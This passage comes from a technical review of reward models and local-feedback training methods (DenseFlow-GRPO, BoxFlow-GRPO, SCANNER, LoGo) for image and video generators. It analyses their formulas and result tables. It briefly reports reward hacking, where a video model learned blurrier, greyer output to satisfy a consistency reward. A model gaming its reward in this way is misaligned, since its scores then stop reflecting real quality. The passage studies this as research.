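Training with HPSv3, the general preference scorer, made the generator worse, mainly because the generator changed the person's appearance. Gemini with a rubric came close to the specialised judge, so rubrics don't always fail at try-on, though this rubric may have differed a lot from the pass/fail lists in the four-reward study. TryOnReward averages three scores, for the garment, the person's identity and visual quality, and its instructions don't depend on counting errors. Its success fits the idea that implicit counting benefited from scoring each aspect separately, although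 Li and colleagues didn't test that on its own either.

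## The case for marking where an error is

Nearly every reward described so far gives the whole image a single advantage. *SpatialFlow-GRPO* (2026), a paper on image editing, calls this the "spatial uniformity assumption". If a good picture has a well-drawn bridge but a six-fingered hand, training reinforces both. The argument for marking the error is that training can then correct the hand separately. When the hand gets a lower reward than the bridge, training on that one picture can make similar bridges more likely and similar hands less likely.

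The update rule has room for local rewards. The sampler adds independent noise at each position in the latent array, so the log-probability of a generation step is a sum over positions:

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = \sum_{h,w} \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)_{h,w}$$

Here $h$ and $w$ are the row and column. Flow-GRPO in effect gives every term in this sum the same advantage, while a local method gives each term its own. Even with a local method, an update aimed at the hand can change the sky, because the network uses the same weights at every position and predicts each position's velocity from the whole picture.

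### From marked points to heatmaps

Much of the work on local feedback for images builds on RichHF-18K, the dataset of scores, marked points and flagged prompt words that Liang and colleagues presented in 2023. It covers about 18,000 images, most of them photorealistic, from Pick-a-Pic, the collection of user choices used to train PickScore. The annotators marked artifacts and prompt mismatches with separate sets of points, so each image has two heatmaps, both brightest where the annotators agreed. A prompt word counts as flagged if most of the annotators flagged it.

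Mismatches between a prompt and an image are harder to locate than artifacts. An annotator can mark a sixth finger, or a blue hat that should have been red, but if the prompt asks for a bridge and the image has none, there is no obvious place to mark. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that absent objects make the mismatch labels ambiguous. The same problem affects local rewards, because a penalty must be applied at a particular position.

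They trained a model to predict all these annotations from the image and the prompt. The model copies the prompt and marks each wrong word, such as "yellow" in "a yellow cat" when the cat is black. They then used its predictions to improve Muse, a different type of generator from those that made the annotated images. They generated eight images with Muse for each of 12,564 prompts and added the best of the eight to a new training set if its predicted score passed a threshold. After Muse was trained on images with high plausibility scores, six people compared it with the original on 100 new prompts. The raters judged the new version's image more plausible in 52% of comparisons and the original's in 17%.

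That improvement came from an overall plausibility score. Liang and colleagues used the heatmaps only to repair finished pictures. They had Muse redraw the flagged area several times and kept the version with the highest plausibility score. They left reinforcement learning on heatmaps to future work.

Researchers were trying similar feedback on text at about the same time. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) rewarded each segment of an answer separately, for example for factual accuracy. In *RLHF-V* (2023), Yu, Yao and colleagues had annotators correct the false passages in a model's answers about images, then gave the corrected passages extra weight in training. Text suits this approach because a model writes it in order, so a wrong phrase comes from a few identifiable steps. An image generator works on the whole picture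 at every step, so a local reward has to target positions in the image rather than steps.

### Confining changes to the flawed area

An early way to use heatmaps in training was to limit where a picture may change. Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Focus-N-Fix*, draw each picture twice from the same starting noise. The original weights produce $\hat I_0$ and the weights in training produce $\hat I$. Training then maximises

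$$r(\hat I, c) - \beta\,\big\|(1-M(\hat I_0))\odot(\hat I_0-\hat I)\big\|$$

where $M$ is a mask that equals 1 in the flawed areas of the original picture and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies position by position. The second term penalises any change outside the flawed areas. The reward $r$ is still one overall score, which for artifacts is the plausibility score from Liang and colleagues' model. Instead of using GRPO, the method calculates directly how the reward responds to the generator's weights.

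The constraint preserves the parts of an image that were already good. In one of Xing and colleagues' examples, unconstrained training on the same reward replaced a picture of a stop sign with an entirely different one. With the constraint, their method has to raise the score mainly by repairing the flawed area. It never assigns a separate reward to each position, so it doesn't have to determine how much each position contributed to a low score.

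### ImageDoctor and DenseFlow-GRPO

*ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assigns rewards by position. Its judge, built on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, works in three stages. In the "look" stage, it lists boxes around areas that may contain flaws. In the "think" stage, it writes an analysis of those areas and of the whole image. In the "predict" stage, it gives the same four kinds of score as the annotators of RichHF-18K. It also outputs one special token for artifacts and one for mismatches, and a small decoder combines each token with features of the image to draw the corresponding heatmap.

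Guo and colleagues trained the judge on RichHF-18K, starting with predicting the scores alone. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the human scores with the flawed areas outlined, had it write reasoning that could have led to those scores, and trained the judge on the results. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded scores and heatmaps close to the human ones, and boxes that covered the flaws without including much else or overlapping each other. Removing the "look" stage harmed the mismatch heatmaps most, while removing "think" did more harm to the scores.

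DenseFlow-GRPO is their method for training a generator on this feedback. It adds a local reward $R_P$, which comes from the heatmaps, to the overall reward $R$, then computes a separate advantage at every position:

$$R_D^i(h,w) = R^i + R_P^i(h,w)$$

$$A^i(h,w) = \frac{R_D^i(h,w) - \text{mean}_j\,R_D^j(h,w)}{\text{std}_j\,R_D^j(h,w)}$$

The formula takes the mean and standard deviation over all the images $j$ in the group, so it compares the woman's hand with whatever the other images show at the same coordinates. The paper doesn't define how to convert a heatmap into $R_P$, but a brighter spot presumably means a lower reward.

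The probability ratio also needs to change, because the one in Flow-GRPO belongs to the whole image. Guo and colleagues use

$$s_t^i(h,w) = \text{sg}[r_t^i]\cdot\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^i\mid x_t^i,c)_{h,w}}{\text{sg}\big[p_\theta(x_{t-1}^i\mid x_t^i,c)_{h,w}\big]}$$

where $\text{sg}$ (stop-gradient) tells the training program to treat a quantity as a constant when it works out how to change the weights. The fraction always equals 1, so the value of $s$ is just the whole-image ratio. But the numerator can still respond to the weights, so the advantage at each position acts through the probability at that position. Guo and colleagues found this more stable than computing a separate ratio everywhere.

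### A better judge or better placement?

They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,300 iterations with several rewards and tested the results on DrawBench, a standard set of prompts. UnifiedReward, in the last column, is an overall score from a vision-language model.

| Reward | ImageReward | CLIPScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.818 | 0.951 | 2.903 |
| RichHF-18K model's scores | 0.879 | 0.944 | 2.921 |
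| PickScore | 1.002 | 0.941 | 2.940 |
| ImageDoctor's scores | 1.029 | 0.956 | 2.960 |
| ImageDoctor's scores and heatmaps | 1.100 | 0.969 | 3.000 |

Guo and colleagues claim a 10% improvement over rewards that give a single score, which matches the rise in ImageReward from 1.002 with PickScore to 1.100 with heatmaps. ImageReward has no natural zero, so a percentage change in it means little. The heatmap run also uses a different judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of local feedback.

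The run that used only ImageDoctor's scores separates the effect of changing the judge from the effect of adding heatmaps. Changing the judge from PickScore to ImageDoctor added 0.027 on ImageReward, 0.015 on CLIPScore and 0.020 on UnifiedReward. Adding the heatmaps added another 0.071, 0.013 and 0.040, respectively. The heatmaps therefore account for just under half to nearly three quarters of the lead over PickScore, depending on the metric.

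Some of even this gain may come from the heatmap revealing flaws that the overall score missed, rather than from showing where they are. A test would be to subtract the heatmap's average brightness from the overall score and train with ordinary Flow-GRPO, but the table has no such run.

The metrics are a further weakness, because all three are overall scores and none counts malformed hands. They may also be biased towards certain rewards. On the test images of RichHF-18K, the dataset's own model has an average correlation of 0.586 with people's scores, far above PickScore's 0.172. Yet using it as a reward raised ImageReward scores much less than using PickScore did. ImageReward and PickScore were both trained on people's choices between images, so PickScore's larger gain may only reflect that the two score images similarly.

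### Recording each defect separately

Zhang and colleagues think heatmaps are the wrong format. A heatmap doesn't attach a reason or a level of importance to each flaw, and the size of its bright areas depends on the discs drawn around the points annotators marked. Vision-language models also produce text rather than maps, which is why ImageDoctor needs a decoder. Their alternative, Structured Defect Grounding, is a list of boxes, each with a type, a reason and an importance score, which a model can write directly.

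In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a ballerina doing an upside-down star jump on a neon skateboard. The detector drew small boxes around the fused fingers on each hand, each with an importance of 22, and one around her slightly distorted face, with an importance of 32. It also drew a large box around the whole dancer, with an importance of 95, because she is standing upright. That box covers about a third of the image and includes her tutu and most of what the generator got right.

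People drew the boxes for the training data, chose the defect types and wrote short notes in Chinese. Gemini 3 Pro expanded the notes into English descriptions, added reasoning and gave each defect an importance score. Its instructions for scoring put visibility first, followed by the effect on the picture's meaning, the defect's size and its position. A score of 70 to 89 means that the defect is clearly visible at normal viewing distance.

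The detector is a version of Qwen3-VL-4B trained on these lists. Zhang and colleagues randomly shifted the coordinates of the training boxes by up to 1% of the image so that the detector wouldn't depend on exact borders. In a second stage, they rewarded it for the position of its boxes (60%), its descriptions (25%) and its importance scores (15%). In the position part, the penalty is 0.8 for missing every defect in an image and 0.3 for a false alarm on a clean image, so training somewhat favours reporting a defect when in doubt.

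### Turning boxes into penalties

BoxFlow-GRPO, their training method, starts from an overall reward $R$ and subtracts a penalty wherever a box lies:

$$R_D(h,w) = R - c_{\text{art}}\,\sigma_R\,W_{\text{art}}(h,w) - c_{\text{mis}}\,\sigma_R\,W_{\text{mis}}(h,w)$$

$W_{\text{art}}(h,w)$ is the importance of the artifact covering that position, divided by 100. If artifact boxes overlap, the highest importance counts, and if there are none, the value is zero. $W_{\text{mis}}$ does the same for mismatches. $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the overall rewards in the group, so the penalties scale with their spread. The advantage at each position follows the same formula as in DenseFlow-GRPO. Unlike Guo and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues compute a separate probability ratio for each position, so clipping can stop the update at one position while it continues at another.

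The coefficients are $c_{\text{art}} = 0.5$ and $c_{\text{mis}} = 0.05$. Zhang and colleagues chose this ratio because the average mismatch box is 9.9 times as large as the average artifact box, and equal coefficients would have made the total penalty for mismatches much greater. For the ballerina, the reward falls by $0.11\,\sigma_R$ across each hand because of its fingers, and by $0.048\,\sigma_R$ across the whole dancer because of the upright pose. At any one position, the penalty for a critical mismatch is therefore less than half the penalty for a minor flaw in a hand. The mismatch's total penalty is still far larger because it covers much more of the picture.

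### When a penalised flaw is still encouraged

These penalties are small compared with the advantages they modify. Suppose four pictures of the woman on the bridge have overall rewards of 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and the highest-scoring one shows the six-fingered hand. The detector gives the hand an importance of 80 and finds no error at the same position in the other three.

The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.0707, so the best picture has an advantage of +1.41. The penalty at the hand is 0.5 × 0.0707 × 0.8 = 0.028, which lowers the reward there from 0.9 to 0.872. The group's rewards at that position now have a mean of 0.793 and a standard deviation of 0.0611, so the advantage at the hand is (0.872 − 0.793) / 0.0611 = +1.29. Training still makes the six-fingered hand more likely, about nine tenths as strongly as it would without the penalty.

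A coefficient of 1 would reduce the advantage to +1.09, and a coefficient of 2 would reduce it to +0.36. Only above about 2.36 does it become negative. More generally, if one picture in a group of $G$ has a flaw at a position, its advantage there changes sign when

$$c\,W > A\,\frac{G}{G-1}$$

where $A$ is the picture's original advantage. BoxFlow-GRPO uses groups of eight. With the published coefficient and an importance of 80, the sign changes only for pictures whose original advantage was between 0 and 0.35, or barely better than average. For a mismatch, even the maximum importance of 100 reverses only advantages below about 0.04.

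A small penalty can still be useful over many groups. Suppose malformed hands are equally common in high-scoring and low-scoring pictures. With an overall score alone, the encouragement and discouragement would cancel out, so training would not tend to remove them. The penalty lowers the advantage at each malformed hand by about 0.35, whether the picture ranks high or low, so on average training discourages them. But this correction is gradual and depends on averages, much like the one an overall score can provide if it registers the flaw. It lacks the immediacy that makes local feedback attractive.

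Zhang and colleagues varied only the mismatch coefficient and kept the artifact coefficient at 0.5, so their tests don't show whether a larger artifact penalty would be better. The table gives the average change across five metrics, relative to the untrained generator.

| Mismatch coefficient | Average change |
|---|---|
| 0.025 | +1.3% |
| 0.05 | +2.4% |
| 0.25 | +0.7% |

At a coefficient of 0.25, three of the five metrics fell slightly below their starting values. Large penalties over large boxes may do harm because they also discourage the correct parts of the picture, such as the ballerina's tutu. This is much less of a concern for a tight box around a hand. The differences may also be partly due to chance, since halving the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 cut the average gain by almost half, even though it changes the advantage at any position by at most about 0.02. An artifact coefficient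 of 2 or 3 would be worth testing, although it would also increase the harm from the detector's false alarms.

#### A mask instead of a penalty

ImageDoctor's public code differs from the formula in the paper and only reduces the weight of flagged areas. According to Zhang and colleagues, the code multiplies the update at each position by $1-H$, where $H$ is the brightness of the heatmap there. If $H$ is 0.8 at the six-fingered hand, the effective advantage falls from +1.41 to +0.28, a much larger reduction than BoxFlow-GRPO's. But if the hand were in the worst picture, the code would weaken the advantage from −1.41 to −0.28, while BoxFlow-GRPO would strengthen it to −1.50.

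The mask therefore largely excludes flagged areas from training. If malformed hands are equally common in good and bad pictures, their effects on training still cancel out, and the generator doesn't learn to avoid them. If the public code produced Guo and colleagues' results, the rise in ImageReward from 1.029 to 1.100 came from learning less from the flagged areas, not from giving each position its own advantage.

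### Results with BoxFlow-GRPO

Zhang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev for 500 steps and Qwen-Image for 1,200, with UnifiedReward-2.0 as the overall reward. They reran DenseFlow-GRPO with ImageDoctor on both generators for the same number of steps, and tested everything on DrawBench. In the table, DeQA measures image quality, and P(real) is the probability that Forensic-Chat, a fake-image detector, assigns to an image being real.

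| Generator and training | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | DeQA | P(real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untrained | 22.84 | 0.912 | 11.75 | 0.876 | 0.211 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DenseFlow-GRPO | 22.88 | 0.945 | 11.57 | 0.864 | 0.199 |
| FLUX.1-dev, BoxFlow-GRPO | 22.91 | 0.915 | 12.14 | 0.877 | 0.228 |
| Qwen-Image, untrained | 23.03 | 0.969 | 10.90 | 0.843 | 0.230 |
| Qwen-Image, Flow-GRPO with UnifiedReward-2.0 | 23.62 | 0.923 | 12.65 | 0.868 | 0.177 |
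| Qwen-Image, DenseFlow-GRPO | 23.14 | 0.941 | 11.07 | 0.764 | 0.195 |
| Qwen-Image, BoxFlow-GRPO | 23.16 | 0.965 | 11.05 | 0.852 | 0.237 |

On FLUX.1-dev, BoxFlow-GRPO improved all five metrics, though three only slightly. Training with Flow-GRPO on the same overall reward lowered P(real) from 0.211 to 0.149. Zhang and colleagues explain that the other methods drifted towards pictures that look like illustrations or anime, which can score well without being better photographs.

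The Qwen-Image results are less clear. Flow-GRPO did better than BoxFlow-GRPO on PickScore, HPSv3 and DeQA, in some cases by a wide margin. BoxFlow-GRPO has the better average change, +1.1% against −1.2%, but only because P(real) fell by 23% under Flow-GRPO. Without P(real), the averages would be +0.7% for BoxFlow-GRPO and +4.3% for Flow-GRPO. BoxFlow-GRPO may simply have moved the generator less far from where it started, although that wouldn't explain why its P(real) rose above the original value.

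P(real) is a reasonable check on stylistic drift, but a picture can look photographic and still show a hand with six fingers. None of the five metrics counts defects. BoxFlow-GRPO also adds the defect detector as a second judge alongside UnifiedReward-2.0, so its results, like those of Guo and colleagues, don't separate the benefit of extra information from the benefit of marking where the defects are.

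In the rerun, DenseFlow-GRPO made FLUX.1-dev 1.0% worse and Qwen-Image 5.1% worse, averaged over the five metrics, including a 9.4% fall in Qwen-Image's DeQA score. This doesn't directly contradict Guo and colleagues, who trained a different generator for longer. The two papers share only one metric, CLIPScore, which rose by 0.018 in Guo and colleagues' experiment and by 0.033 in the FLUX.1-dev rerun, but fell by 0.028 in the Qwen-Image rerun.

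### Local rewards for lettering and video

Local feedback suits lettering because the prompt specifies the words and each word occupies a definite area. In *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a judge called TextDART outlines and transcribes each piece of text in an image, marking every malformed character. TextDART is not given the requested words, because they might lead it to read a garbled word as correct. Each word then gets a reward for its spelling and the shape of its letters. The training method, SCANNER, compares that reward with the rewards for the same word in the other images, wherever it appears in them, and applies the resulting advantage to the area around the word.

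The position of a word isn't settled in the first generation steps, so SCANNER starts with an overall advantage and gradually replaces it with the local ones:

$$A_k(h,w) = \omega_k\,A^{\text{overall}} + (1-\omega_k)\,A^{\text{local}}(h,w)$$

The weight $\omega_k$ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise added at each step $k$ decreases. In one test, Qwen-Image-2512 drew 84.6% of English words correctly when trained with the overall advantage, 85.7% with local advantages and 87.8% with this mixture. The gain may not come entirely from locating errors. The figures for the overall advantage are identical to those for plain Flow-GRPO, so the other runs may also have benefited from SCANNER's changes to clipping and the drift penalty.

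*LoGo* (Ma, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trained three video models that take an image and a camera path and generate what the camera would see. A common failure is that a door or chair changes as the camera moves. The method estimates the depth of every pixel, combines the frames into one 3D scene and divides the scene into small cubes, about 3,000 for a video of 240 frames. It then projects the scene back into each frame and measures how much the colours and depths differ from those in the video. Each cube's reward depends equally on its own error and the average error of the whole video.

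The table shows how closely the reconstructed scene matched the frames of new videos, in decibels (higher is better). The depth estimates come from a different model than the one used in training.

| Video model | Before training | Overall reward only | Overall and local reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingbot-world-v2 | 16.0 | 17.1 | 18.2 |
| UniWorld | 16.8 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Lyra-2 | 17.7 | 18.6 | 19.0 |

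Adding the local reward helped all three models. On a second test, with real camera paths from the DL3DV dataset, it also improved on the overall reward each time, by 0.3 to 2.0 decibels. These results support local correction when the error map is fairly accurate. They don't show that a judge model's heatmaps or boxes are accurate enough, because the error maps here come from geometry.

The local reward was also open to hacking. When Ma, Sharma and colleagues used it alone on Lingbot-world-v2, the scenes became as consistent as with the full method, but the HPSv3 score fell from 5.09 to 4.47. They suspect that the model had learned to make blurrier edges, which reduce depth errors, and greyer colours, which reduce colour errors. The evidence is mixed, since the same model's visual quality score on VideoReward, another scorer trained on human preferences, rose from 0.21 to 0.32.

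## Whether overall scores register local errors

There would be much less reason to mark local errors, such as a six-fingered hand, if they reliably lowered an image's overall score. Hong and colleagues tested how reliably existing judges score flawed images lower. They collected 202 pairs of generated images, with both images in a pair made for the same prompt, and used human judgement to label one as free of artifacts and the other as flawed. They recorded which image each judge scored higher.

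| Judge | What it measures | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ImageReward | Human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | Quality and match with the prompt | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Aesthetic Score | Visual appeal | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | Image quality | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
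| MANIQA | Image quality | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Grounding DINO | Presence of requested objects | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | Match with the prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| ArtifactReward | Artifacts | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Guessing would give 0.5, and with 202 pairs the margin of error is about 0.07. HPSv2 and DeQA are therefore no better than guessing, while Aesthetic Score and MANIQA are worse. For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", HPSv2 gave the clean image 0.280 and the flawed one 0.299, while Grounding DINO, an object detector, gave both a perfect 1.0. That score is arguably correct for an object detector, since distorted scissors are still scissors.

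The two images in a pair differ in more than the flaw. HPSv2 may detect a bent handle and still score that image higher for its colours, so its result of 0.53 shows only that artifacts rarely determine which image it scores higher. The effect on training is much the same whether HPSv2 misses the artifacts or detects them but gives other features more weight.

### Ties and wrong choices

Hong and colleagues count a correct choice as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a wrong choice as 0. If $C$ is the number of correct choices, $W$ the number of wrong ones and $N$ the number of pairs, the accuracy is

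$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{C-W}{2N}$$

so it depends only on how far correct choices outnumber wrong ones. This suits GRPO fairly well. When a judge gives a clean and a flawed image the same score, both get the same advantage, and the update favours neither. A wrong choice gives the flawed image the higher advantage, so it does active harm.

UnifiedReward separated only 110 of the 202 pairs, but it was right in 78% of those, close to ArtifactReward's 80.5%. Its main weakness is that it often fails to separate images. GRPO partly compensates for this by dividing by the group's standard deviation, so a score difference can have a strong effect even if such differences are rare. If 23 images tie at 0.8 and one scores 0.7, the lower-scoring image gets an advantage of −4.8 and the others get +0.2 each.

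HPSv2 never ties, but its correct choices outnumber its wrong ones by only 14, compared with 62 for UnifiedReward, 71 for ImageReward and 122 for ArtifactReward. If the images in a training group resembled these pairs, HPSv2 would discourage artifacts on average, but only about a ninth as consistently as ArtifactReward.

### Training under each reward

Hong and colleagues trained the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps. They used HPSv2, Grounding DINO and ORM as separate rewards, then combined HPSv2 and Grounding DINO. They also tested the reward from the earlier T2I-R1 project, which combines all three judges with a question-answering model.

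Each run mainly improved the metrics closest to its reward. Training on HPSv2 raised aesthetic scores but made the images match their prompts less well, while training on Grounding DINO or ORM did roughly the reverse. The HPSv2 run's metrics began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Combining HPSv2 with Grounding DINO was steadier, but it produced the same bent rackets and duplicated limbs as training on either reward alone. Hong and colleagues tracked ArtifactReward's score during these runs without training on it, and the score did not rise meaningfully in any of them.

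They present the distortions as reward hacking, but their figures suggest that training mostly left existing artifacts in place rather than making them much more common. On EvalAlign, in which a vision-language model grades how faithful images are to reality, the smaller Janus-Pro scored 0.764 before training and between 0.756 and 0.784 after the five runs. The larger model scored 0.869 before training and between 0.854 and 0.906 after.

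The choice of rewards also limits the conclusion. Hong and colleagues didn't train on ImageReward or UnifiedReward, the best overall scorers on the 202 pairs. They also didn't test newer judges such as HPSv3 or UnifiedReward-2.0. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that a version of UnifiedReward-2.0 builds on a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters. The runs show that training on judges with little sensitivity to artifacts doesn't remove artifacts, but they leave open whether training on another overall score could.

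### Adding a judge for artifacts

ArtifactReward uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a judge and improves the question it is asked without changing its weights. Hong and colleagues first asked the judge whether an image contained unrealistic artifacts. A language model then examined the cases the judge got wrong, proposed reasons for the errors and rewrote the question. The procedure kept the versions that best predicted the human labels. One of the resulting versions mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, with an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

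Hong and colleagues repeated all five runs with ArtifactReward added. The table shows the change on WISE, a test in which GPT-4o grades images on criteria including realism and aesthetic quality.

| Original reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetic, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
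| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.568 → 0.520 | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.673 → 0.600 |

Realism improved in all ten comparisons. Aesthetic scores fell clearly in the six where the original reward included HPSv2, but stayed above those of the untrained generators. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less saturated colours. With Grounding DINO, which doesn't reward strong colours, adding ArtifactReward improved both measures. EvalAlign's faithfulness score also rose, to between 0.876 and 0.930 for the smaller model and between 0.925 and 1.068 for the larger one. All these scores come from AI models, so they are weaker evidence than people's counts of malformed hands and rackets would be.

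#### Was the test separate from the tuning?

Hong and colleagues tuned the question on "approximately 200 samples" of clean and flawed images and tested it on 202 pairs. The similar numbers raise the suspicion that the two sets overlap, and neither the paper nor the supplement to its conference version states whether the images are different. If they overlap, the accuracy of 0.80 partly measures how well the question fits the data used to tune it.

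The damage should be limited, because the procedure changes only a few sentences and can't memorise individual images the way new weights could. But it still selects whichever wording happens to suit those images. The results also leave out the untuned question, so it isn't clear how much the tuning helped. The improvements on WISE and EvalAlign don't depend on the 202 pairs, so they are better evidence that ArtifactReward works.

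#### One number can register artifacts

ArtifactReward and HPSv2 both return a single number for the whole image, so scalar output can't be what stops HPSv2 from registering artifacts. They differ in what the number measures. A general preference score such as HPSv2's weighs artifacts against colour, composition and everything else people like, so other qualities can outweigh a flaw even if the judge detects it.

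How developers train a judge may affect how much its score reflects local errors. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) compares two judges with the same architecture, both meant to assess aesthetic quality and texture, one trained on ratings of single images and the other on choices between pairs. The generator trained with the first judge produced images with fewer artifacts. The annotators who compared pairs had to consider how well the images matched the prompt first, then structural distortion, texture and aesthetic appeal, in that order. A distortion would therefore decide a choice only when both images matched the prompt about equally well, which may be why the pairwise judge learned less about distortions.

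*WeLM-Image* (2026) trains its generator using four judges, with a separate judge that assesses only visual naturalness, including flaws such as incoherent local details and over-smoothed textures.

### PickScore's narrow range

Yu and Lu doubt that preference scores can still train strong generators, because PickScore gave similar scores to nearly all of their 307,772 images. Its average score for each of the four generators was between 0.887 and 0.907, with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

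Since GRPO rescales the scores within each group, their narrow range is not a problem by itself. In the first example of the woman on the bridge, a standard deviation of 0.0141 still produced full-sized advantages. PickScore's spread among images for the same prompt is probably smaller than 0.04, but Yu and Lu don't report it.

Small score differences matter only if they rank images in the wrong order. PickScore gives the same image the same score every time, so a small gap between two images isn't random noise and may reflect something people care about. Shen and colleagues' inpainting experiments support this. Training BrushNet on PickScore's selections raised GPT-4's rating by more than three points, whereas training on randomly selected pairs left it at 79.2, about where it started.

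Further evidence comes from FLUX.2-dev, one of the four generators that Yu and Lu measured. When Ban and colleagues added PickScore to their faithfulness checklist, the trained model went from losing most comparisons with the original to winning most of them. Their training method isn't GRPO, but it also depends on how images for the same prompt compare, so PickScore evidently still distinguished usefully between them.

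Yu and Lu's own training runs don't test PickScore. They describe one run as using Flow-GRPO's original preference reward, but it used the LAION aesthetic predictor, which scores the image without using the prompt. This run lowered FLUX.2-dev's GenEval 2 score from 83.2 to 81.9, which is unsurprising given that reward.

#### Agreement with GenEval 2

A more serious problem is that PickScore and GenEval 2 agreed on which of two images was better only 52.5% to 56.7% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from pairs where neither image is more correct. FLUX.2-dev averages at least 0.95 on 150 of GenEval 2's 800 prompts, and two images for such a prompt will often both be correct. GenEval 2 still ranks them by small differences in its judge's confidence, and no preference model could be expected to predict that order. If half of all pairs were like this, and agreement on them were at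 chance, an overall agreement of 56.7% would mean 63.4% on the other half.

PickScore may register a wrong count or colour but give more weight to appearance, or it may not register the mistake at all. Comparing two different images can't distinguish between these explanations, because the images nearly always differ in appearance as well.

### One image, two prompts

In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) show the judge one image with two prompts, one correct and one incorrect, and check which prompt scores higher. For the picture of the woman in a blue hat, the prompts might differ only in the word "blue" or "red". Because the image is the same, lighting and style can't favour either prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on several existing tests, where guessing would give 50%. The last column is an ordinary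 test of preferences between images.

| Judge | Positions (WhatsUp) | Relations (CVBench) | Counting (CVBench) | Who does what (Winoground) | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 50.6 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 54.6 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 56.2 | 54.2 | 65.7 |
| ImageReward | 52.0 | 51.8 | 55.6 | 56.8 | 65.1 |
| HPSv3 | 85.9 | 79.1 | 62.7 | 66.9 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.0 | 89.2 | 70.5 | 83.4 | 56.6 |

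PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward can barely distinguish a correct spatial relation from an incorrect one, and a preference for attractive images can't explain that. They do detect some other kinds of mismatch. PickScore scored 73.8% on another counting test, and it was right about 81% of the time when the wrong prompt added or replaced an object or attribute. Low agreement with GenEval 2 therefore probably has two causes: PickScore misses relations and many counts, and appearance may outweigh the mistakes it does detect.

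HPSv3 is much better, but on most of these tests it does worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model with no training on image preferences. Su and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's starting point and conclude that preference training weakened its ability to understand images. HPSv3's developers say they started from the older Qwen2-VL, so some of the gap may come from the difference between the two Qwen generations. But Su and colleagues also saw visual understanding fall when they trained a small Qwen3 model on preferences themselves. Changing fewer weights hardly helped. Training the model's probability of answering "yes", instead of adding a regression head, preserved most of the ability but reduced preference accuracy by two points.

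Adding pairs with one image and two prompts to the training data did help. The judge improved at reading images without getting worse at predicting preferences. Generators trained with it also did better on GenEval than those trained with HPSv3, although HPSv3's training data had six times as many preference pairs. This judge still returns one number, so again the training data mattered more than the form of the output. The same method can't train a judge to recognise artifacts such as a sixth finger, though, because they are equally wrong under both prompts.

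The size of the error matters too. In *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, some test pairs came from prompts that differed in one spatial relation and others from prompts that differed in two or three. All 12 judges did worse when only one relation changed:

| Judge | One relation changed | Two or three changed |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 46.1% | 55.1% |
| HPSv3 | 60.6% | 69.7% |
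| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| SpatialScore | 93.9% | 97.8% |

Newer general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro register this kind of error far better than the older preference scorers. SpatialScore, which was trained on such errors, does better still.

### Flaws edited into good images

A stricter test for artifacts is to take a good image, add one flaw and score both versions. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) did this with images for 750 prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the editing instructions and an image model carried them out, for example by misspelling "COFFEE" on a shop sign or pointing a shadow towards the light. People then sorted the results, keeping subtle but real errors as valid flaws and setting aside edits that should not affect the score, such as changes the prompt allows.

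Khan and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B as judges. When the judges scored each image on its own with simple instructions, 46% to 55% of valid flaws left the score unchanged. Asking for separate scores on several aspects reduced this to 33% to 47%. Violations of physics and common sense were the hardest to detect. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and the judges sometimes described an error in their written explanation without lowering the score.

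Even these figures flatter the judges. The measure counts any change in the score as a detection, apparently including a rise. Harmless edits changed the scores nearly as often, as the published results for Gemini and Qwen show when one looks at changed scores instead of unchanged ones:

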